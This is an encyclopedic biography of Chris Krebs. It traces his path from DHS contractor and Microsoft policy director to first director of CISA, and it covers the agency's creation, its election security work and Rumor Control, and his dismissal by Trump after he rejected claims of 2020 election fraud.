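# Chris Krebs: a career in cybersecurity policy, from Microsoft to the first directorship of CISA and private consulting

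## From infrastructure protection to Microsoft and back to government, to June 2018

Chris Krebs is an American lawyer and cybersecurity official. In November 2018 he became the first director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency. President Trump dismissed him two years later, after Krebs publicly contradicted claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Before leading CISA, he worked on infrastructure protection for more than a decade as a government contractor, a political appointee, a consultant and a policy director at Microsoft.

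### What the Department of Homeland Security can and cannot order

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened in 2003 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. It handles border control, disaster relief and transport security, and helps protect critical infrastructure, the systems a country depends on, such as power, water, communications and banking. Federal policy sorts these into 16 sectors. When Krebs ran infrastructure protection in 2017, his office coordinated the work on all 16 and managed six of them directly, according to the DHS *Christopher C. Krebs Biographical Summary*. Other departments led where they knew the industry better, as the Treasury did with banks. Elections became a branch of the government facilities sector in 2017.

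Companies own most of this infrastructure, and state and local governments run much of the rest. DHS has no general power to tell an electricity company or a county election office how to secure its computers. Congress has granted such powers piecemeal, often to an industry's own regulator, and the states guard their control of elections. So DHS mostly offers warnings, classified briefings and free security tests. Owners may turn these down or ignore what a test finds.

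There are exceptions. DHS could set security requirements for plants that held dangerous chemicals, and it can issue a binding operational directive, an order that civilian federal agencies must follow to fix or prevent a security weakness. Even an order did not guarantee quick results. One directive required agencies to make their email harder to fake, with deadlines of 90 and 120 days for parts of the work. In April 2018 Senator Claire McCaskill asked Krebs how many agencies had complied. He had no figure, and explained that some agencies had forgotten about some of their email domains. The exchange appears in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' record of his confirmation hearing, *Nomination of Christopher C. Krebs to be Under Secretary* (2019).

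The National Protection and Programs Directorate (NPPD), which later became CISA, was responsible for this work within DHS. It had five parts in 2018, according to *Senate approves Krebs to lead NPPD* (2018) in the trade publication FCW. One handled cybersecurity and communications, another handled infrastructure protection, and a third analysed risks to both. The other two were the Federal Protective Service, which guards government buildings, and an office that managed biometric identity records. Krebs told the senators that the directorate had begun as "a hodgepodge" of programmes, which its name reflected.

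By then NPPD had nonetheless become the government's main civilian cyber office. FCW reported in *Christopher Krebs picked to lead NPPD* that, in the year before Krebs's nomination, NPPD worked on removing the Russian company Kaspersky Lab's software from federal networks. It also helped companies after the WannaCry ransomware attacks and coordinated the federal response to Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in widely used processors.

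### Early posts and consulting, 1999 to 2014

Krebs gave the fullest account of his early career in December 2021, to the congressional committee investigating the attack on the Capitol (House January 6th Select Committee, *Interview of Chris Krebs*, 2021). He earned a bachelor's degree in environmental sciences from the University of Virginia in 1999 and moved to Washington. He attended George Mason University's law school in the evenings for four years, finished in 2007 and passed the Virginia bar that summer. Neither degree was in computing, and his expertise and most of his later jobs were in policy and risk management.

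During law school, Krebs worked as a contractor for the DHS office that preceded NPPD. In 2007 he became senior adviser to Bob Stephan, the assistant secretary for infrastructure protection. This was a Schedule C appointment, a type of political appointment for policy and support staff who normally leave with the administration. It ended in January 2009, when George W. Bush left office.

He then followed Stephan into business, and the two set up Dutko Global Risk Management, a consulting practice inside the Washington lobbying firm Dutko Worldwide. After "a couple years" Krebs moved to Obsidian Analysis, a risk management consultancy with government and corporate contracts, which he left for Microsoft in 2014. ISC2's *Christopher Krebs*, a later conference biography, also lists Obsidian and Dutko, but without dates.

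The dates therefore rest on his memory. He was not under oath, but the committee's lawyers reminded him that knowingly making a false statement to them would be a crime. He got at least one date wrong, placing his Senate confirmation on 23 June 2018, eleven days after it happened. The years he gave are probably right, but the months and days are uncertain.

### Microsoft, 2014 to 2017

At Microsoft, Krebs was director for cybersecurity policy on the company's US government affairs team. According to his official CISA biography, *Christopher Krebs*, he "led Microsoft's U.S. policy work on cybersecurity and technology issues". Someone in this kind of job follows bills, regulations and procurement rules that could affect the company's products, argues its position to officials and trade associations, and tells its engineers and lawyers what the government is likely to ask for next. Because Microsoft's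 software runs on much of the federal government's equipment, the work involves constant contact with the officials who set security policy, including those at DHS.

Krebs's own work at Microsoft is less clear. He told the House January 6th Select Committee that he was "tangentially associated" with some election security work, because the company could see part of the hacking aimed at the Democratic National Committee and others in 2016. He agreed that he had not focused on elections professionally before late 2017.

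A speaker biography, InfoconDB's *Chris Krebs*, credits him with contributing to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing cyber risk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so this is best read as his own account. NIST published the first version of the framework in February 2014, after a year of consultation with industry, so most of any contribution to that version would date from his consulting years. Work on the revised version, published in 2018, overlapped with his time at Microsoft.

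His jobs also put him close to two federal plans. The National Infrastructure Protection Plan, which sets out how government and infrastructure owners share the work of protection across the sectors, came from the DHS office where he advised Stephan, and a new edition was in preparation as he left. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which divides up responsibilities after a serious cyberattack, was developed with advice from industry while he was at Microsoft. It would be surprising if he had nothing to do with either, but DHS's two biographies of him do not credit him with a part in them. DHS mentions only "a formative role in a number of national and international risk management programs" during his first spell there. The biographies are also not much more independent than a speaker's note, since the department was describing its own senior official.

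### Back at DHS: the hurricanes of 2017

Krebs returned to DHS in March 2017 as senior counselor to Secretary John Kelly, advising on cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and resilience. In August, according to the DHS biographies, the president appointed him assistant secretary for infrastructure protection, a post that needs no Senate vote. FCW dated that appointment to March. Suzanne Spaulding, who had led NPPD under President Obama, had left in January and her post was vacant, so the order of succession made Krebs acting head of the directorate. He held both posts at once, the second under the title of Senior Official Performing the Duties of the Under Secretary.

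Krebs had expected to work on cybersecurity. A week and a half after he started as assistant secretary, Hurricane Harvey hit Texas, and Irma and Maria followed in September. He told the House January 6th Select Committee that hurricane response took up most of his time until December. He flew to Puerto Rico three or four times, first on the Monday after Maria's landfall, when most of the island had no power.

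The federal government divides its disaster work into numbered support functions, and NPPD was responsible for communications. In this response, it could bring together those who had equipment and those who had transport, but it owned no phone network on the island and could not order a company to rebuild one. Krebs told the senators in April 2018 that his staff had worked with AT&T and other carriers, and with the Defense Department through FEMA, the federal disaster relief agency. The carriers had mobile cell towers mounted on light trucks. The military flew trucks to Puerto Rico on C-5 transport planes from an air base near Atlanta, and more equipment went by barge.

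Krebs claimed that this restored communications faster than any other essential service on the island. This was his own assessment, made at a hearing on his promotion, and power was out for so long that communications could come back first without coming back quickly. People who had been on the ground told McCaskill that their inability to talk to one another was the biggest obstacle to delivering supplies. The two accounts can both be true, since communications could have recovered before other services but still been down when relief workers needed them most.

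Krebs acknowledged faults in the season's response. NPPD had drawn up a list of 50 areas for improvement, and when McCaskill asked for the most important, he gave two. She then asked to see the other 48. First, the staff who tracked damage to physical infrastructure had worked too far apart from those who handled cyber and communications problems, so he moved the centre that monitored physical infrastructure into the one that monitored cyber and communications. Second, he argued that power and phone service matter in a disaster zone as well as food, water and ice, because everything else is harder to deliver without these services. NPPD was working with FEMA to give such repairs higher priority before the 2018 season.

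### Nomination and recusal

The White House announced on 7 February 2018 that it would nominate Krebs as under secretary, which would make him NPPD's permanent head. HSToday, a homeland security news site, dates the nomination to 13 February, probably when it formally went to the Senate. FCW quoted members of both parties who welcomed the choice: Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman who had known Krebs for years, and John Ratcliffe, a Republican who called him "a great pick". The head of USTelecom, the telephone companies' trade association, also praised him.

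Before the hearing on 25 April, Johnson's committee received eight letters of support with 58 signatories. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that one letter carried 48 names, including Michael Chertoff, a homeland security secretary under Bush; Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator; and Spaulding. The signatories argued that Krebs's mix of DHS and private-sector experience made him "uniquely qualified". Nominees' allies routinely organise such letters, and some signatories came from the same small professional world as Krebs. Spaulding's endorsement carries more weight because she had held the job before him and, as an appointee of the other party, had no obvious reason to flatter the administration.

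That same mix raised the question of conflicts of interest. When asked at the hearing whether anything in his background might present one, Krebs said no, then amended his answer a moment later. He said he had consulted ethics lawyers and that for 11 months he would stay out of "particular matters" involving Microsoft or the National Cyber Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes safe computing. Counted from April 2018, that period would end in March 2019, two years after he joined DHS. This fits the ethics pledge Trump required of his appointees, which barred them for two years from matters closely tied to a former employer.

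The recusal covered only "particular matters", a term in ethics law for decisions about identifiable parties, such as a contract or an investigation. Krebs could still shape general policy on software security, which affected Microsoft and every other supplier. None of the senators pursued the point. They asked mainly about elections, where DHS was expanding its help to the states, and about rivalry between agencies over cybersecurity. Senator Heidi Heitkamp, a Democrat, told him she expected him to "throw some sharp elbows". McCaskill said her staff had interviewed him and called him "the real deal".

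### Senator Wyden's hold

The committee approved the nomination, but in May Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, blocked it over an issue largely unrelated to Krebs's qualifications. Since November 2017, Wyden had been pressing DHS about IMSI catchers, often called Stingrays after one brand. These devices imitate a cell tower so that nearby phones connect to them, which lets the operator identify and track the phones and sometimes intercept calls. Police use them, and foreign spies can too.

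In a letter of March 2018, Krebs called malicious use of the devices "a real and growing risk" and disclosed that DHS had observed activity in the Washington area that appeared to come from them. DHS had not traced the activity to anyone, and it lacked the technology and money to locate the devices, as FCW reported in *Senator freezes DHS cyber nominee over Stingray info* (2018). Wyden then learned that a DHS official had given federal employees a detailed presentation on the subject on 6 February. He and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, asked Krebs to make the slides public. DHS had marked them "For Official Use Only", a label for sensitive but unclassified material.

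When the slides did not appear, Wyden placed a hold on the nomination. A hold is one senator's refusal to let the Senate fast-track a vote. It cannot defeat a nominee, but it forces the Senate to spend time on debate and voting, as Wyden's office explained in *Wyden Places Hold on Top Cybersecurity Nominee*. In *Nomination Objection*, his statement in the Congressional Record, Wyden (2018) said he would object until DHS removed the marking and made the slides available for release.

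DHS never met that condition. Krebs met Wyden on 17 May, and five days later the Department of Homeland Security (2018) sent the senator a letter signed by Krebs. Krebs wrote that he had ordered a review of the slides, that their marking was correct and that they would stay unpublished. But he disclosed that NPPD had run a small pilot project with sensors around the capital from January to November 2017, and that these had picked up suspicious signals near sensitive sites, including the White House. He added that NPPD had not confirmed what the signals were and that, as he understood it, investigators from other agencies had traced some of them to legitimate cell towers. NPPD had no power to pursue the matter itself.

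In the letter, Krebs also mentioned reports that "nefarious actors may have exploited" weaknesses in SS7, the signalling system that links phone networks, to target Americans' communications. In *Wyden Demands Action from Phone Companies and FCC*, Senator Ron Wyden's office called this the government's first acknowledgement of reported SS7 attacks in the United States. It also described the pilot's results as evidence of "rogue spying devices" near the White House, although Krebs's letter had left open whether there had been any such devices.

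Wyden had dropped the hold by 24 May. He had not obtained the slides, but he had an official statement he could quote in public, which was part of what he wanted the slides for. Krebs had withheld the document and accepted a delay of about two weeks. The Senate confirmed him by voice vote on 12 June, as The Hill reported in *Senate confirms Trump Homeland Security cyber pick*, and he took the oath as under secretary on 15 June 2018. He said he was excited to drop the long title. He also wanted to change the directorate's name, and his top legislative priority was a bill, then stalled in the Senate, to turn NPPD into CISA.

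## Turning NPPD into CISA and running the new agency, 2017 to 2020

### Why both parties wanted a new agency

The plan to replace NPPD predated Krebs's time in charge of the directorate. Jeh Johnson, Obama's last homeland security secretary, backed a cyber-focused agency in 2016, and Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in June 2017, as MeriTalk reported when the bill became law. The House passed it that December. A Senate version had cleared committee by spring 2018, according to CyberScoop's *Senate panel advances Krebs nomination to lead NPPD*, but the full Senate did not vote until October.

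One complaint about NPPD was that its name gave no hint of cybersecurity. Krebs thought a clearer name would help him recruit, and told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the chance to "go hunt for the Russians" across federal networks would appeal to candidates. Senator Heitkamp called the directorate "misnamed" and said it lacked focus. She also worried that because several agencies shared responsibility for cybersecurity, each could blame another after a successful attack. Ron Johnson, the committee's Republican chairman, hoped never to hold another confirmation hearing for the post under its old title.

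NPPD's position within DHS was also a problem because, as part of headquarters, it relied on central offices for support such as hiring and purchasing. Operating agencies like FEMA and the Coast Guard handled much more of this themselves, and the bill's supporters wanted the cyber agency to have the same status.

Ron Johnson blamed "turf wars" for the delay, saying an objection had kept the name change out of that spring's spending law. He did not name the objector, but he proposed a meeting between DHS and the Senate Intelligence Committee, whose chairman he had just spoken to. That suggests the resistance came from people who wanted the intelligence agencies to keep their lead in cybersecurity.

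It is hard to say how much Krebs did to get the bill creating CISA passed. The House had approved it before Trump nominated him, and the senators who questioned him already supported it. He argued for it publicly during its last year in Congress and then had to carry it out. The Senate passed an amended version on 3 October 2018, the House accepted the changes on 13 November, and Trump signed it three days later.

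### What the CISA Act changed

Much of the *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018* is renaming. NPPD became CISA, and its under secretary became a director who reported to the homeland security secretary. The Act let the sitting under secretary continue as director, so Krebs didn't need a second confirmation.

Congress required three divisions, for cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications, and moved the biometric identity office to the department's Management Directorate. The secretary had to decide where to place the Federal Protective Service after a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The service left CISA in 2019. The agency had then lost two of NPPD's five parts within a year and was more clearly focused on cybersecurity and infrastructure.

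The Act gave DHS no new powers. Section 5 rules out reading it as a grant of "programmatic, regulatory, or enforcement authorities". It also protects other agencies' existing powers, which probably made the bill easier to pass. Section 6 authorised no extra money. CISA was to help infrastructure owners "upon request", as NPPD had done.

At the signing, Krebs said the Act "elevates the cybersecurity mission within DHS" and streamlines its operations, HSToday reported. The US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, also praised the Act. Its members had little reason to object, since the new agency had no more power to regulate them than its predecessor.

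### Three goals and a way to measure them

At his confirmation hearing, Krebs had set out three goals for NPPD: defend civilian federal networks and secure federal buildings, manage risks to functions the whole country relies on, and improve security generally by giving others tools and advice. His authority was strongest for the first, while the other two depended on persuasion.

He also told the Senate that success could be measured by how long it takes to detect, investigate and remove an intruder. These times are better measures than the number of warnings sent or meetings held, because an intruder who stays for months can steal more and is harder to remove. But they can be measured only if someone notices the break-in and reports it. Senator Kamala Harris asked Krebs whether a state election agency should have to tell DHS if it was hacked. He replied that it depended on what counted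 as a hack, since outsiders scan some systems thousands of times a day. He saw a case for reporting an actual break-in to registration data, but Congress was still debating the rules.

Even on federal networks, the measures could show poor results. The SolarWinds intrusion, discovered a month after Krebs left office, had gone unnoticed in several departments for much of 2020.

### Giving orders to federal agencies

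A 2014 law on federal information security gave the secretary of homeland security the power to issue binding operational directives. DHS first used it in May 2015, when it gave agencies 30 days to fix their most critical weaknesses. Federal News Network reported that Jeanette Manfra, a senior cybersecurity official at NPPD, considered the power extremely valuable because it let DHS require improvements it could previously only suggest. Krebs's organisation drafted the directives and pressed agencies to comply, and the CISA Act later assigned this work to the director.

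On 13 September 2017, in Krebs's first autumn in charge of NPPD, DHS issued a directive ordering federal agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company. Antivirus programs can read almost every file on a computer, and DHS feared that the Russian government could exploit that access, with or without the company's help. Agencies had 30 days to find the software, 60 days to plan its removal and 90 days to start removing it.

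An oversight panel of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology examined compliance on 14 November 2017, just after the second deadline (*Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity*, 2018). Manfra testified that 94% of agencies had reported back and about 15% had found Kaspersky products, so most agencies only had to search their systems and report that they had found nothing.

Kaspersky sued, and Krebs cited the lawsuit when he declined to discuss the case in detail at his confirmation hearing. The courts later ruled against the company. Ron Johnson complained that intelligence officials had known about the founder's KGB background and had let the company grow in the United States without a public warning. Krebs wanted to catch such products earlier by giving purchasing officials intelligence about suppliers before they signed contracts. He did not want his staff to approve each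 product, which he said would create a years-long backlog.

The email directive of 16 October 2017 was harder to carry out. It required agencies to adopt DMARC, a system that lets the owner of an internet domain ask other mail servers to report, quarantine or reject messages that fail an authenticity check. Agencies had 90 days to start monitoring, 120 days to meet the website security requirements and a year to move to rejection. Each domain needs its own setting, so a forger could still use the forgotten domains that Krebs described to Senator McCaskill.

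GAO's *Information Technology* (2020) found that directives had often strengthened federal cybersecurity, but that agencies and DHS had not always finished the work on time. Under the 2015 order, for example, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 weaknesses within 30 days, according to GAO figures reported by ExecutiveGov, so nearly a third took longer. The report also found that DHS did not consistently check that agencies had fully complied.

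DHS replied that it would check compliance through two existing programmes, according to FCW's *CISA touts CDM, CyberStat as key cyber compliance tools* (2020). Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation puts monitoring tools on agencies' networks, and CyberStat brings officials together to review an agency's security. The monitoring tools were the more promising remedy because DHS could use them to see some weaknesses itself.

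In April 2019 CISA replaced the 2015 order with a stricter one that gave agencies 15 days to fix critical weaknesses and 30 days to fix those rated one level lower. In September 2020 it told civilian agencies to publish policies for receiving reports of security flaws from outside researchers. Krebs had questioned the funding and flexibility of a related proposal in 2018, a DHS "bug bounty" that would pay hackers for the flaws they found. He then told Senator Maggie Hassan that he welcomed any tool that would help.

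### A voluntary test, from request to report

States and localities did not have to follow these orders. DHS could offer them a risk and vulnerability assessment, in which its staff looked for ways a hacker could break into a system.

In 2018, a state election office that wanted an assessment had to request one, sign a legal agreement with DHS, and settle which systems the testers could attack and how. Some offices also had to install patches and other upgrades first. The test usually took about two weeks. The team began from outside, probing systems connected to the internet and sending staff fake emails to see who would click. It then moved inside the network to find out how far an intruder could get. Afterward, it gave the office a confidential report that listed the weaknesses it had found and suggested repairs.

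The office decided what to do next. McCaskill stressed this at the hearing because many states feared a federal takeover of elections. She praised the states that had asked for help and said that asking showed professionalism.

The voluntary approach made results hard for outsiders to judge. Krebs would not say publicly which states were using which services, so voters could not tell whether their own state had tested its systems or fixed the problems found. The number of completed assessments is a much better measure of DHS's activity than of how secure the systems became.

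### Election security, from April 2018 to autumn 2020

In April 2018, Krebs told senators that 17 states and 8 local jurisdictions had requested assessments. He believed about nine of the states' assessments were complete and expected most of the rest by the end of May or soon after. He said the wait was due to preparation, not a backlog, and promised that any state or locality that asked for an assessment before the midterms would get one in time.

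Between 10 and 15 people at DHS worked full-time on election security. McCaskill called this "woefully inadequate" for a country with so many election systems. Krebs replied that others worked on elections part-time and that DHS was supporting thousands of security specialists across the country. McCaskill was unconvinced because states had cut their budgets for years and could not match private salaries for computer experts. Congress had just given the directorate $26.2 million to expand its help. Krebs had also hired Matthew Masterson, a former chairman of the Election Assistance Commission, the federal body that advises states on running elections.

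Security clearances were another weak point. Harris said officials in 30 states had full or interim clearances, those in 15 were waiting and those in five had not applied. Krebs said he could get an urgent warning to any state within hours, and could authorise an official to see secret material for a single day. Harris objected that he would have to repeat the authorisation each time. Krebs's answer covered emergencies, but officials also needed regular briefings to know what to prepare for.

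By the November 2018 midterms, all 50 states had joined a new DHS-funded centre through which election offices shared threat information. DHS had also run a national exercise with 44 states that August. After the vote, DHS and the Justice Department reported no evidence that foreign interference had materially affected election infrastructure or campaigns' systems. DHS could take some credit for the preparation, but the result does not show that its defences stopped a serious attack. Manfra had said in the spring that DHS had yet to detect Russian activity on state systems that season.

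By autumn 2020, CISA had added remote penetration tests, which let its staff test more election offices without travelling to each one. The most important change was the increase in votes with a paper record, from roughly 82% in 2016 to about 95% in 2020. Krebs had urged states in 2018 to keep a paper trail and check it with a statistically sound audit, so that they could detect and correct an error or a hack in the count. CISA mainly advised and pressed states and counties, which chose and bought the equipment. Congress had provided $380 million in 2018 and another $425 million in late 2019 for election improvements.

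Krebs and Ron Johnson had also discussed public confidence at the 2018 hearing. Johnson thought hackers would find it very difficult to change a national vote count and saw "great danger" in overstating the threat. Krebs agreed and said that efforts to reassure the public had to catch up with people's fears. CISA acted on this in October 2020 when it opened Rumor Control, its web page on false claims about the vote.

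### Critical functions and essential workers

Krebs's second goal was to change how the government thought about infrastructure. The 16 sectors group companies by industry, but hackers often attack several industries at once, and one failure can spread from a phone network to banks and hospitals. He told the senators that the government should first identify the functions the economy depends on, then the critical components within them, and then decide what suppliers must disclose. In some cases, it might need to bring manufacturing back to the United States.

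In April 2019, CISA published a list of 55 national critical functions, such as generating electricity, supplying water, conducting elections and providing internet access. The list was a starting point for analysis and imposed no duties. Its value depended on tracing which companies and components each function needed. This was slower work, and CISA relied on industry for much of the information.

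On 19 March 2020, as states began to close workplaces because of COVID-19, CISA issued guidance listing workers essential to keeping infrastructure running, such as power plant operators, telephone repair crews, food workers and medical staff. The guidance was advisory, and governors and mayors decided which businesses could stay open. They needed a list within days and had good reason to use one that already existed. Many used CISA's in their stay-at-home orders, so it affected millions of jobs. CISA revised the guidance several times that year.

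### What the auditors found

Krebs inherited much unfinished work. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2018), testimony given the day before his confirmation hearing, credited the Department of Homeland Security with important progress in protecting federal networks and infrastructure. But the department had not shown that it had fully carried out most of the 29 recommendations GAO had made to it since fiscal year 2016, on matters such as intrusion detection and the assessment of its cyber workforce.

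The fullest audit of the reorganisation, GAO's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* (2021), came out four months after Krebs's dismissal and assessed CISA's progress on its own three-phase plan. CISA had finished the first two phases, which produced a new organisation chart and combined several incident response centres. It had meant to complete the third phase by December 2020, but by mid-February 2021 it had done only 37 of its 94 tasks. Another 42 were past their latest planned dates, including a memorandum on who would do what in a cyber incident.

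Krebs was not to blame for all of this delay. He and his deputy left in November 2020, before the deadline, and the pandemic had taken up much of the agency's last year under him. Even so, most of the third phase was unfinished after he had led CISA for two years, and the agency had problems besides missed dates. It had assessed its cyber workforce in 2019 but was still working out which skills it lacked and how to fill those gaps. It had also not aligned staff appraisals with its new structure and goals.

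GAO also interviewed representatives of the 16 infrastructure sectors, half from government councils and half from industry ones. Seven said the organisational changes were unclear, seven said CISA had not involved them in developing guidance, and five complained of slow responses. But GAO found that CISA had generally done well at using evidence to plan its reforms and at involving its own employees. The reorganisation had created the confusion about structure, which weakened one of the main arguments for the change, that outsiders would find the new agency easier to understand.

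DHS accepted all 11 of GAO's recommendations. Kylie Bielby reported in HSToday that the department promised an updated task list and an overall deadline. In March 2021, CISA's leaders declared the third phase over and passed the remaining tasks to the divisions. The new deadline for those tasks was the end of December 2023, three years after the original. CISA produced a workforce planning strategy in 2022, and GAO has since closed every recommendation as implemented.

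## The 2020 election and the dismissal

### Who ran the election

States and localities run US elections. They register voters, choose the equipment, count the ballots and certify the results, so profiles that credit Krebs with running the 2020 election are wrong. CISA gave states and localities advice, threat warnings and free security tests. On election day it also hosted an operations centre where officials from all levels of government sat with voting equipment suppliers. If machines failed somewhere, the supplier could explain why and local officials could describe the backup plan.

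CISA did not investigate election fraud. Krebs (2020) explained the division of responsibility in *Examining Irregularities in the 2020 Election*, his written testimony to the Senate a month after his dismissal. He wrote that CISA's job was the security of election systems, while fraud was a matter for the FBI and for state and local law enforcement. He saw one overlap, in foreign campaigns to deceive voters, which CISA did work on.

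### Rumor Control

CISA opened Rumor Control on 20 October 2020, two weeks before election day. In the announcement, CISA (2020) quoted Krebs's warning that foreign adversaries might make "sensational claims that overstate their capabilities". He later called these "perception hacks", in which a small or imaginary break-in can damage trust if enough people believe it mattered.

The first test came almost at once, when Democratic voters received emails, apparently from the far-right Proud Boys, that threatened them unless they voted for Trump. CISA posted an entry explaining that ballots are secret in every state, so the senders could not carry out the threat. Little more than a day after the emails appeared, Director of National Intelligence John Ratcliffe, who had praised Krebs's nomination in 2018, publicly blamed Iran for them.

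Each entry began with a true statement labelled "Reality", then gave the rumour in one sentence, then explained the facts at length. CISA's *Rumor Control Page Start-Up Guide* (2023), which offers the page as a model for local election offices, explains that the true statement comes first because opening with the rumour can spread it further. For the same reason, it advises offices to check how widely a rumour has spread before they answer it.

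One rumour CISA faced was that Joe Biden was stealing votes with an intelligence agency's secret supercomputer, "Hammer", and a program, "Scorecard". A blog named the American Report made the allegation on 31 October. Its source was Dennis Montgomery, a former defence contractor whose business partner had told the FBI that Montgomery faked a weapons-recognition test for Pentagon officials. Sidney Powell, a lawyer who had represented Trump's former national security adviser Michael Flynn, repeated the claim on Fox Business on 6 November and on Fox News two days later. *Bogus Theory Claims Supercomputer Switched Votes in Election* (2020) reports that she replied "Stay tuned" when fact-checkers asked for her evidence. Krebs called the story "nonsense" on Twitter on 7 November and "still a hoax" the next day.

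The Dispatch reported that his first post also drew on Rumor Control. The relevant entry in CISA's *Election Security Rumor vs. Reality* addresses the broader rumour that "a bad actor could change election results without detection", and lists safeguards such as software tests, audit logs and paper ballots. It does not mention Hammer or Scorecard.

Two computer scientists, Dan Wallach of Rice University and J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan, told the fact-checkers how such safeguards would expose the supposed hack. Each ballot scanner prints a paper total of the votes it has read. Precinct totals add up to a county's total, and county totals to the state's. If a hacker changed the state total, it would no longer match the county totals, and a changed county total would no longer match the printouts and the ballots. Nearly every state checks the reported results against the printouts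 before it certifies them.

### From election day to the dismissal

Election day, 3 November, was quiet for CISA. Krebs described it to reporters as "just another Tuesday on the internet", with the usual scanning and probing of election systems. A few election offices had technical trouble early in the morning. CISA also told other federal agencies about a reported attempt to exploit a known software flaw.

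The fraud claims grew as the count went on. By 6 November, according to Security Today's *Election Security* (2020), Rumor Control had added an entry on the claim that poll workers gave certain voters Sharpie pens to spoil their ballots. News organisations called the election for Biden on 7 November.

On 12 November Trump claimed on Twitter that machines made by Dominion Voting had deleted 2.7 million of his votes, as Goodin (2020) reported in *After Trump tweets Defcon hacking video, voting security experts call BS*. The same day, the executive committees of two election security councils, one for government and one for industry, issued their joint statement. The statement directly contradicted him, according to FCW's *DHS panel says 2020 vote was 'most secure in American history'* (2020).

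NASS's *Joint Statement from Elections Infrastructure Government Coordinating Council* (2020) called the election "the most secure in American history" and said there was no evidence that any voting system had "deleted or lost votes, changed votes, or was in any way compromised". Five of its ten signatories were from government: Bob Kolasky, an assistant director at CISA; the chair of the Election Assistance Commission; the presidents of the national associations of secretaries of state and state election directors; and a county election supervisor from Florida. The other five were from industry, and three of them worked for voting equipment companies.

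The signatories relied heavily on paper records. Every state with a close presidential result had one for each vote, so officials could recount the ballots and correct mistakes. They also cited pre-election equipment testing and the certification of voting systems. Krebs did not write or edit the statement, but he reviewed it, authorised CISA to publish it and promoted it on Twitter.

By then he expected to lose his job. RNZ's *Top official on US election cybersecurity tells associates he expects to be fired* (2020), a Reuters report, described White House requests to edit or remove material on Rumor Control. One source said the rebuttal of the supercomputer claim had caused particular anger. Politico's *Top US cyber official expecting to be fired* reported that he had expected dismissal since just after election day, so the conflict predated the joint statement. Bryan Ware, who led CISA's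 cybersecurity division, resigned on 12 November, and a US official told Reuters that the White House had asked him to resign.

At the Senate hearing in December, Krebs gave his own account of the pressure over Rumor Control. He said officials had approached his staff about it, but not him. He had told his staff that he approved the content and that anyone who objected should call him. "I never got that phone call or visit," he said.

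On 16 November the computer scientist Matt Blaze (2020) posted *Scientists say no credible evidence of computer fraud in the 2020 election*, a letter from 59 election security specialists, including Alex Stamos, soon to be Krebs's business partner. Krebs cited the letter on Twitter on 17 November. According to Mediaite's *Trump's Top Cyber Official at DHS Shoots Down President's Voter Fraud Talk* (2020), he addressed only "allegations that election systems were manipulated" and quoted the experts' view that such claims were "unsubstantiated" or "technically incoherent". Trump dismissed him that evening in two tweets.

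### Did anyone hack the vote?

In two tweets, Trump called Krebs's recent statement on the election "highly inaccurate, in that there were massive improprieties and fraud". Both appear in WHYY's *CISA Director Chris Krebs fired after trying to correct voter fraud disinformation* (2020). Trump's examples were votes by dead people, the exclusion of poll watchers, late voting, and "glitches" in machines that changed Trump votes to Biden votes. The joint statement had specifically ruled out only the last of these.

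Hand counts are the best test of the claim about machines because they do not depend on the software. Georgia, which used Dominion equipment statewide, counted its presidential votes three times, once by hand, and Biden won every count. The hand count exposed a mistake in Floyd County, where officials found more than 2,600 ballots missing from the original tally. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2020) attributed this to officials' failure to upload some votes. Georgia found this human error only because it went back to the paper ballots, and the missing votes were too few to overturn Biden's lead of more than 11,000.

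In Michigan, Trump's supporters cited a report on voting machines in Antrim County as evidence that 68% of the votes there were unreliable. Krebs told the senators that he had read the report, and that 68% was the share of log entries that carried some kind of alert. The report also presented one message as a sign that someone had tried to wipe the records. Krebs, drawing on his time at Microsoft, thought it was probably a placeholder left by poor coding. The day after he testified, officials counted the county's presidential ballots by hand, and the margin changed by about a dozen votes.

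A later review in Arizona supported Krebs's assessment of the election, even though the people behind it were not on his side. In 2021 the state's Republican-led Senate hired a firm whose chief executive had promoted claims of election fraud. The firm's hand count of Maricopa County's ballots gave Biden a slightly larger win than the official result.

Hackers got into some election-related systems in 2020. According to Krebs, Russian hackers entered two and took voter information from one, although the same data was publicly available elsewhere. They did not reach any equipment that cast or counted votes. Krebs was responsible for assessing whether hacking or faulty machines had changed the result, and the evidence strongly supports his conclusion that they had not.

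### Other kinds of fraud

Krebs testified that the joint statement "does not address voter fraud". This is a fair reading of its sentence about voting systems, but its opening claim was not limited to those systems, and the signatories also expressed confidence in the "integrity" of elections. CISA's Rumor Control page also covered some fraud claims, including in an entry added in October on why forged military and overseas ballots would be hard to pass off as real. Many people understandably thought CISA was vouching for the whole election.

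At the hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Examining Irregularities in the 2020 Election* (2022), Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, accepted that the election had been secure against foreign interference. But he did not think Krebs had examined whether dead people or noncitizens had voted, and he said Trump's supporters were upset because they took "most secure" to mean there had been no problems at all. Krebs later told Senator Rob Portman that people had conflated security with fraud, and that the signatories "absolutely were not" speaking about fraud.

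The evidence on fraud therefore has to come from people other than Krebs. Attorney General William Barr, a Trump appointee, said on 1 December that the Justice Department had seen no fraud large enough to change the result. Senator Tom Carper, a Democrat, told the hearing that Trump's side had lost 59 of 61 court cases. Earlier in the hearing, Kenneth Starr, the former judge who had investigated President Clinton, told Paul that most of the cases had failed on procedural grounds, such as whether the plaintiff had a right to sue.

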